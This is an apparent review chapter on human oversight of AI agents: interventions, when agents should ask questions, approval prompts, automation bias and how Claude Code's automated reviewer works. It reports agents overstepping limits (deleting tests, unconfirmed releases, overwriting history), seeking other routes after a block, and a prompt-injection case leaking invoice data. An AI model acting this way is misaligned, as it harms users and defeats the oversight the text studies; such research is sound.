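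People often step in partway through a run to clarify the goal. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) records each time a user intervened while agents translated large programs from C to Rust. There were 29 interventions, between one and eleven per program, and each took about five minutes. Ten clarified what the task required. Six corrected agents that had gone off course, including one that deleted 21 tests it should have updated. Another agent answered routine questions on the user's behalf, so the 29 interventions do not include every time the system asked for a decision.

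Checkpoints are pauses planned in advance, so they happen even if no one has noticed a problem. Designers can place them at regular intervals, after a warning sign such as repeated actions, or at a fixed event. *PAUSE* (2026) uses a fixed event, stopping coding agents just before their first change to the source code, whether or not they have shown signs of trouble. A fixed event also suits the planner, because her agent's error is falling and every step succeeds, so she would get no warning. A pause between preparing the data and training the first model would let her look at a day of strawberry sales that stop at noon, while a mistake is still easy to correct.

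Two Cocoa users checked the list of papers the agent had found before letting it continue. One of them explained that correcting an early step later would mean rerunning everything after it. Two others thought it more efficient to let the agent carry on while they read, because the next step would already be under way if the last one needed no changes. Both approaches are sensible for a task that takes minutes. When a step takes all night, letting the agent carry on risks wasting that time, but pausing it also loses the night if the reviewer is asleep.

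Catching up with a run after a break also takes effort. Two Magentic-UI participants had trouble working out what the agent had done while they were busy with another task. Tools such as *MUSE* (2026) summarise the trace to make this easier. Four Magentic-UI participants wanted to return to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there, but the prototype did not allow this.

### Accepting the result and watching afterwards

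People mostly correct an agent after it has stopped. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. They objected to what it had done after about 46% of turns. Waiting for the agent to finish wastes little time there, because the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, but it would waste much more in a run that lasts a month.

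Developers also rejected a good deal of finished work. Users saved only 59% of the code that agents wrote to their projects, mostly because they chose to leave the rest out. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all the saved code, users kept 65% of its output, compared with 56% when both wrote it. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may have been better in those sessions, or users may have examined it less.

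Their security results make the second explanation hard to dismiss. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code that agents wrote almost alone, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but people were clearly accepting code with flaws they had not seen. They would accept the planner's forecast in the same way, and its smaller error would give them more reason to do so.

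After deployment, it is important to know whether a mistake has spread beyond the system that made it. In 90.5% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' data, the developer only wasted effort or lost trust, and another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. The damage reached outside systems in five of those 11, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases. For example, agents published a release without confirmation or deleted unsaved work.

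These figures are reassuring about coding with a developer at the keyboard, but Tang and colleagues warn against drawing broader conclusions from them. When the logs showed a problem being fixed, the fix followed a developer's complaint 91% of the time, and the agent corrected itself only 3% of the time. The method exaggerates this difference because the study counted only episodes in which a developer objected, so it left out errors that the agent fixed before anyone complained.

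Nobody has noticed the planner's error, and watching the dashboard for longer would not help her, because it relies on the same distorted sales records. She needs a separate source, such as a daily count of products that ran out, and even then she can only improve the next order.

### How often people step in

The largest study of when people step in is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

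Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Users who have switched off approvals can no longer object by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt instead. Some of the increase in interruptions may therefore be objections that would previously have been refusals. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and it is unclear from the data whether they were watching.

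The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

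People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

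Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns, slightly less often than users interrupted it. They describe this figure as much lower than Anthropic's. Their developers were early adopters working on public projects, mostly at a later date than those in Anthropic's data. The two teams may also have counted different things as a question, so neither figure should be used as a general rate.

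The February figures also predate a change in the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that most individual and team plans switched in August 2026 to a default that lets the agent work for longer without manual review. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Many new users now start, without practice, at the level of autonomy that experienced users used to work up to. This supports the view that autonomy is a design choice, though users share in that choice because they can still change the setting.

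The best evidence on longer work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours. The agent may have finished much sooner. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

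The finding shows that people still took part in work of this size, but not that the tasks would have failed without them, since supplying a password and rescuing a failing experiment both count as interventions. People may also have checked the remaining tasks, because someone who reads everything and finds no fault is not counted as intervening. OpenAI adds that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and a count of interventions within tasks largely omits those decisions.

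None of these records can show whether the interventions were right. A user may stop an agent that was about to succeed, or insist on a worse method, and the log will look the same as it would for a good correction. To find out, someone would have to run the same tasks with and without the intervention and compare the results.

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with a language model playing the user. On 162 questions that required web searches, files or calculations, Magentic-UI alone answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user that had read a human-written solution to each question, it answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Those requests may not account for the whole gain, because the simulated user also commented on the plans and, in 18% of tasks, supplied the final answer when the agent had none. The planner forecasting next month's demand for strawberries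 has no such solution to consult.

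## When should the system stop and ask?

If the agent asked the planner how to treat days when a shelf was empty, she could prevent the strawberry mistake with a one-sentence answer. But an agent that asked about every doubt would leave her much of the work, so it needs a way to choose its questions. Horvitz gave LookOut a rule for this based on expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

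### Acting, waiting and asking

Let p be the probability that the user wants a particular action. Suppose that if she wants it, the outcome is worth 1 if the system acts and 0.4 if it does nothing, because she can still do the job herself. If she doesn't want it, the outcome is worth 0 if the system acts and 1 if it does nothing.

The expected value of acting is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, or simply p. The expected value of doing nothing is 0.4p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.6p. The two are equal when p = 1/1.6 = 0.625, so the system should act only if p is higher than that. In general:

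threshold = harm of an unwanted action / (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one)

Harm and benefit are differences in value from doing nothing, in this case 1 and 0.6. If the unwanted action is irreversible and worth −9, the harm rises to 10 and the threshold to 10/10.6, or about 0.94. Horvitz used values from 0 to 1, but a wider scale gives the same rule because only the ratio of harm to benefit matters.

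The threshold also depends on what the user is doing. An unwanted calendar window is more of a nuisance to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers it.

Asking is a third option. Suppose the user always answers correctly and each question imposes a loss of 0.1 on her, so asking is worth 0.9. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.6p, which is greater than 0.1 when p is above about 0.17. Acting has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is greater than 0.1 when p is below 0.9. The system should therefore ask when p is between about 0.17 and 0.9. Horvitz's version is slightly more general because the value of asking can depend on whether the user wanted the action.

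| Action | Cost of asking | Do nothing if p is below | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Reversible | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Irreversible | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Irreversible | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

As the penalty for asking a question rises, the range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks. For the reversible action, the range disappears at a penalty of 0.375, where both thresholds reach 0.625. For the irreversible action, asking is still worthwhile over a wide range at that penalty.

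LookOut could apply this rule because its classifier supplied the probability p. An agent told to "improve our demand forecasts" first has to notice that the instruction is ambiguous. If it never considers that sales might differ from demand, it has no probability to compare with a threshold and will proceed as if it were certain.

### What a long run adds

A wrong guess by LookOut affected one appointment. In a long run, later steps build on earlier ones, so a wrong assumption spoils more work the longer it goes uncorrected. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a limit on the value of an answer. If 30% of the actions taken so far depend on the missing information, the answer can be worth at most 70% of its initial value.

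They tested the idea by removing information from 84 tasks and supplying it at different points in the run. On short tasks of 6 to 20 actions, agents that never learned the real goal solved 40% of them, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, about the same as with complete instructions. Learning it 30% of the way through gave a rate of 50%, and from 70% onwards the information no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, helped less at the start but lost its value more slowly.

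In the paper's detailed results, clarification after the midpoint sometimes helped, although according to the abstract it is worse than none at all. On code repair tasks of up to 121 actions, learning the goal 90% of the way through raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. Agents can presumably rewrite code more easily than undo some other kinds of work. Each figure comes from only about 20 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

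The planner could also schedule reviews in case the agent fails to ask. Choosing how often to hold them resembles a problem in fault-tolerant computing. Programs that run for days save their state at intervals, so a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. Saving more often puts less work at risk but takes more time. In 1974, John Young published a simple formula for the best interval.

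Suppose a review takes C hours and happens every T hours, so that reviews take up C/T hours per hour of running. If r errors occur per hour and each spoils the work done before the next review, an average of T/2 hours, then errors waste rT/2 hours per hour of running. The total time lost, C/T + rT/2, is smallest when T is the square root of 2C/r. With ten-minute reviews and one error every 20 hours, the best interval is about 2.6 hours.

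If each review catches only half of the errors, an error survives one extra review on average and spoils 1.5T hours of work instead of 0.5T. The best interval falls to about 1.5 hours. Even at that interval, the time lost to reviews and spoiled work rises from 13% of running time to 22%.

The calculation assumes that errors arrive independently at a steady rate, that each one spoils all the work that follows until someone catches it, and that returning to the last sound state takes no time. It also values an hour of the planner's time the same as an hour of the agent's. If her hour is worth ten of the agent's, the best interval between perfect reviews is about eight hours.

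Two of these assumptions fit the planner's problem badly. Misunderstandings about the goal are there from the start, so the first review should come early. A wrong assumption in the plan is also less obvious than a crash, and someone who misses it once will probably miss it again.

### Do agents notice what they have not been told?

To test whether a system asks when it should, researchers usually remove details from a complete task and give them to a language model that plays the user. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 software problems. It gave coding agents either the full or the shortened description and recorded whether they asked anything in their first three turns.

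Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened problems when told only that it could ask if something was unclear. With a prompt stressing that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% and asked unnecessarily about 3% of the complete problems. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same encouragement, asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the complete problems. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt.

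Agents were better at using answers than at noticing that they needed them. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to interact, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given full descriptions. It asked roughly four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder asked about six, but they got roughly the same amount of information. Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

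Some gaps are not visible in the instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five obstacles, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, into each of 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. On software tasks, no model exceeded 10%.

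These drops are so large partly because a single unresolved obstacle was enough to fail a task. On the database tasks, Claude's questions resolved 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read the task description and not explore. Asking questions at the beginning therefore helps settle the goal, but is not sufficient. The planner's agent, for example, might have no reason to ask about strawberries until it finds a day when sales stop at noon.

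One remedy is to have a separate agent look for gaps. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on shortened software problems and solved 69.4% of them, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the method on different coding tasks, using a score that rewarded necessary questions and penalized unnecessary ones. The method averaged 27%, compared with 25% for simply prompting the model.

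Fang and colleagues' own method averaged 41%. It generates possible questions and two plausible answers to each, writes three programs per answer, and runs all the programs on the same inputs. It keeps a question only if the two answers lead to consistently different results. This resembles Horvitz's rule, since a question is worth the user's time only if the answer could change what the system does. The planner's agent could train one forecast that treats an empty shelf as low demand and another that treats that day's demand as unknown. If the two would lead to different orders, it could ask her which treatment to use.

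Even so, with GPT-5.5 the method asked only 37% of the necessary questions, up from 15% with simple prompting. Later models may do better.

Personal assistants face a similar problem with preferences that the user never states. *π-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks for five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. The models inferred or asked about between 43% and 67% of the unstated needs, and the simulated user had to bring up the rest. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on this measure but met about 62% of the requirements for the finished work, more than several models that had anticipated more needs.

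A good final result can therefore hide how much the user had to contribute. The benchmark's simulated user eventually supplies every missing requirement, but the planner can't mention the empty shelves because she hasn't noticed the problem. The test also showed that memory can replace some questions. When the researchers removed earlier related sessions, the share of needs that agents anticipated fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, while completion fell by only 2.5 points.

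*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 11 models, completed 94% of the easier explicit tasks but only 44% of those with vague requests, such as ordering lunch. Two-thirds of its failures on vague requests came from asking too little. But Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions and did worse, so asking more often was not enough.

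### When confidence is misleading

Horvitz's thresholds work only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that users want about 90% of the actions to which the system assigns a probability of 0.9. Suppose an agent estimates p at 0.95 for a group of reversible actions, but users want only 80% of them. If asking a question carries a loss of 0.1, the agent will act without asking, and its average loss will be 0.2, twice the loss from asking.

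Trinh and colleagues found two versions of this problem. Some agents were confident in wrong beliefs and never detected a gap in their knowledge. Others recognised that they were uncertain but still made the mistake. Better probability estimates might help the first group, while the second needs a rule that makes them ask when they are uncertain.

An agent can also be sure that it knows how to train a forecasting model and still have little idea what the planner means by "improve". A single confidence score could easily hide that doubt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a prompt that makes a model estimate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately. On several benchmarks, this led to better decisions about when to ask than existing methods did.

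Edwards and Schuster describe their two-agent system as well calibrated because it asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. This pattern is useful, but it is weaker than strict calibration, because an agent can ask more on harder tasks and still be overconfident on all of them.

Overconfidence also leads agents to act when nobody has asked them to. In another part of their test, Chen and colleagues gave agents the time, the place, the state of the phone and a record of the user's habits, but no instruction. The agent had to choose whether to act, ask for permission or stay silent. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, 60% were unwarranted interventions and 20% were missed opportunities to help.

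### What an interruption costs

Too many questions can cancel out the time that delegation saves. In the deployed coding sessions described earlier, agents asked questions in only a few per cent of turns, but an agent that asks once every hundred steps could still ask dozens of questions in a month's work. People may also read each question less carefully as the number grows.

Timing also affects how disruptive an interruption is. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), cited by Gulati and colleagues, found that task outcomes depend on when an interruption occurs. More recent work cited by Zhu and colleagues shows that people tolerate non-urgent interruptions from agents poorly. Horvitz measured how long people read an email before opening the calendar themselves. The delay grew with message length and then levelled off, so LookOut waited accordingly before offering help.

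The benchmarks count questions or conversational turns, which is only a rough measure of how much the system disrupts the user. Their simulated users have no other work to interrupt. For a real person, one question during a meeting may be more disruptive than five at the end of the day.

This is a reason to collect questions and ask them together. Suppose the planner needs ten minutes to get back to her own work after an interruption and one minute to answer each question. Six separate interruptions would take 66 minutes of her time, while a single interruption with all six questions would take 16. But while the agent waits to ask, it either leaves work undone or builds on a guess. It should ask immediately about anything that most of the later work depends on, such as the definition of demand, and save questions about chart colours for the next checkpoint.

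Current agents do not seem to time their questions this way. Gulati and colleagues ran three models through 100 sessions each, drawn from seven office tasks, and let them ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, first asking around the halfway point on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The tasks were difficult even with complete instructions, so poor timing is not the main reason for these low rates.

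### When nobody answers

If the user didn't reply, LookOut could safely withdraw after a wait, which was longer when it estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help. But the planner's agent may ask a question on Friday evening and still have two days of work to do before she sees it.

If the user doesn't reply, her silence is weak evidence of what she wants, because she may not have read the question. The agent should therefore keep roughly the same probability estimate and choose between acting and doing nothing. Suppose it estimates a 0.8 probability that she wants a new forecast deployed, which is low enough to justify asking. If she doesn't answer, the agent could go ahead if deployment is reversible, since the threshold for reversible actions is 0.625, but it should hold back if deployment is irreversible, since that threshold is 0.94.

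A deadline changes the threshold for an irreversible action surprisingly little. If an action the user wants becomes worthless once the deadline passes, the value of not taking it falls from 0.4 to 0, but the threshold drops only from 0.94 to 0.91. An automatic countdown, as at level six of the older scale of automation, treats silence as permission. That may be acceptable for a draft chart, but not for an action the user can't undo.

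The agent can also continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, rather than stop everything or guess. In the planner's case, it could train both versions of the forecast, work out how the orders would differ, and save the results as drafts while the last approved model stays in use. This uses some computing time but does not change what the shops order.

However, if the old model's forecasts are getting worse, every day of waiting loses sales. The planner should decide before the run which model to fall back on, how long the agent may wait, and whom it should ask if she is away. The benchmarks provide no evidence about which of these defaults works best, because their simulated users always reply.

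If the agent goes ahead on an assumption, it should record the assumption where the planner will see it, since it is hard to find later. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed requirements from software documents and tested whether eight language models could find the parts of the code that implemented decisions the documents no longer specified. The best score was about 0.56, from a model that also had a structured map of the code. A score of 1 would mean finding every such part with no false alarms. A written list of assumptions would spare the planner some of this search, although it can include only the assumptions the agent has identified.

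## Does approving each action keep people in control?

The planner can't count on her agent to raise the strawberry problem, because it won't ask if it has no doubts. An approval prompt appears whether or not the agent has doubts, because the software around the agent triggers it before certain kinds of action, such as running a command or sending a file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classes approval prompts as the only kind of safeguard that pauses the agent to let a person decide.

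### What a prompt asks of the person

Approval prompts became the usual safeguard partly because they are easy to build. The developer decides which kinds of action need permission, and the user approves or rejects each one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes a typical example, Claude Code, which could read a project's files freely but needed approval to edit them or run commands. Requiring approval also has intuitive appeal. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* observes that the riskier the setting, the more people want a human to make the final decision.

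That decision is hard to make well. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out that the reviewer has to know what she originally allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note then lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that sending the file would break her rule.

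Some prompts don't even make the action clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let every action through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The planner might see "Deploy forecast model 14?", but she can't answer sensibly without knowing what the shops would order as a result.

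### Why people approve too much

Automation bias, under the standard definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, includes both following an automated system's bad advice and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The planner could make both mistakes, deploying the model because the agent recommends it and assuming that the shelves are full because no alarm has gone off.

Wrong AI suggestions can make people much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For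 very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Other experiments have found much less deference to wrong advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision to follow a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Dratsch and colleagues counted only cases with wrong advice. Clinicians may also be harder to sway once they have made their own decision.

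*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research which found that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails, and that this affects experts as well as novices. Reviewers may therefore pay less attention to an agent's actions as the agent becomes more reliable.

Habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition, is a separate problem, known in hospitals as alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors override more than 90% of the drug-allergy alerts they see when prescribing. Many of those overrides are justified because the alerts are often irrelevant.

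Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined more than a million reminders to 112 clinicians in New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, although simple habituation would predict a decline. The number of alerts and their repetition seem to matter more than how long people have been seeing them. The study was observational, however, so other differences between clinicians could explain the results.

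People also miss things they rarely encounter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to drifting attention. Approving an agent's actions is the same kind of task, since most requests are harmless and the dangerous one looks much like the rest.

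### Anthropic's test of manual approval

Before making automated review the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared it with manual approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

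The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which it calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company's totals give the full breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the automated reviewer, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, only six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate did not change with session length.

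Anthropic also found that its customers approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Many had arranged to see fewer prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Finally, the company examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with automated review.

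### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. *Check the box!* cites some evidence that responsibility helps, from flight simulations in which holding people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. But these testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was plainly dangerous. Both facts should have made it easier to catch.

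The fall from 17% to 5% fits the research on fatigue, but Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans has a similar problem, since users may have more good reasons to change a plan than to refuse a routine command. That comparison is still a useful hint that people engage more when there is something to discuss.

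The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and this selection could even reverse the result. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of automated ones. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, so automated review would look slightly worse. The real flagging rates may be very different, but the comparison means little without them. Users also choose their review mode, possibly based on the task.

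Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let it run longer. But it published some unflattering caveats and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that it compared an automated reviewer with habitual clicking. Studies with other designs have found that people catch far more problems. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious, using one of four kinds of prompt.

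| Study and type of prompt | Bad requests among those shown | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, ordinary prompt | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt explaining the consequence | 6 of 12 | 76% |

Research on rare targets would predict this pattern, but the tasks and participants also differed, as did the kind of mistake (an unwanted lounge pass versus a destructive command). People busy with their own work may notice very little. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed, and technical experts sometimes did worse because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

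Anthropic's experiment is therefore good evidence that routine approval by a distracted user is a weak safeguard. It does not show whether a machine would do better than a reviewer who sees few requests, gets the relevant evidence and has a reason to care.

### How automated review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. The software allows actions from a fixed list of safe tools, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. It suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
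2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. It sends everything else, including most commands and web requests, to a separate language model. This reviewer first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the reviewer considers the action again at greater length. It checks a list of forbidden kinds of action, then a list of exceptions, then whether the user authorised this action.
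5. If the reviewer still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person. If there is no one to ask, it ends the run.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the reviewer. But the reviewer also lacks context. It would probably approve the new model, because it would see that the planner asked for better forecasts and allowed the agent to deploy them, but not that strawberry sales stop at noon.

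Reviewing an action twice blocks fewer harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones through. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the longer one cut this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The dangerous set contained only 52 actions, all from real sessions with an overeager agent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it could take "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

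Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that wrote synthetic attacks to test it. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic says this should not be taken as the rate in real use. In a separate test with the reviewer on, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models through planted instructions succeeded. Little of that result is due to the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

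Even a reviewer that misses few dangerous actions can let some through over a long run. If it misses 11% of them and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous actions gets through is 69%. When damage can't be undone, a fixed limit on what the agent can access is safer than reviewing each action.

In auto mode, a person controls actions through a policy instead of approving each one. She can say which code repositories and storage the reviewer should trust, forbid further kinds of action, and add exceptions. The reviewer enforces some prohibitions even if she asks it not to. For example, it will not approve sending secrets outside the organisation, so she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, but a setting inside a project's files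 cannot switch it on.

### Fewer prompts

Automated review relieves overloaded approvers by removing most of the prompts. The alternative is to make the remaining prompts more demanding. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and mostly found either frequent prompts or automated reviewers that gave users little insight or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action its permissions covered, and they found no way to approve any in advance.

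Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts don't by themselves make people better at answering them. In one version, an automated reviewer handled eight of the 18 actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that exceeded the task. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% when they had to decide on every action. Claude Code partly avoids this weakness by sending a blocked action back to the agent first.

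A third version let participants set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve each action. Because 81% of the rules were "ask", participants were still asked about most of the excessive actions. They approved 67% of those, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The experiment can't show why they approved more. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked.

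Every private-data action in the simulated day went beyond what the task required, so choosing "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the work. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it. The others chose reasonably, given that they didn't know which actions were coming, but the result suggests that four broad categories are too coarse and that an interface should show which future actions a rule would cover. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well people are protected.

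Rules also don't stop every unwanted action. Software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked. Agents are also designed to look for another route after a refusal, so an agent blocked from using one command may be able to get the same result with another.

### More demanding prompts

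Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence for better prompts. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the malicious requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The most developed version, which presented the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the action, reduced it to 24%. In the invoice example, people read that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor.

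Most of the gain came from supplying the evidence. Organising it improved results by about eight more points after statistical adjustment, with an interval from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. It made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps. The median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and people found the work considerably harder. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%.

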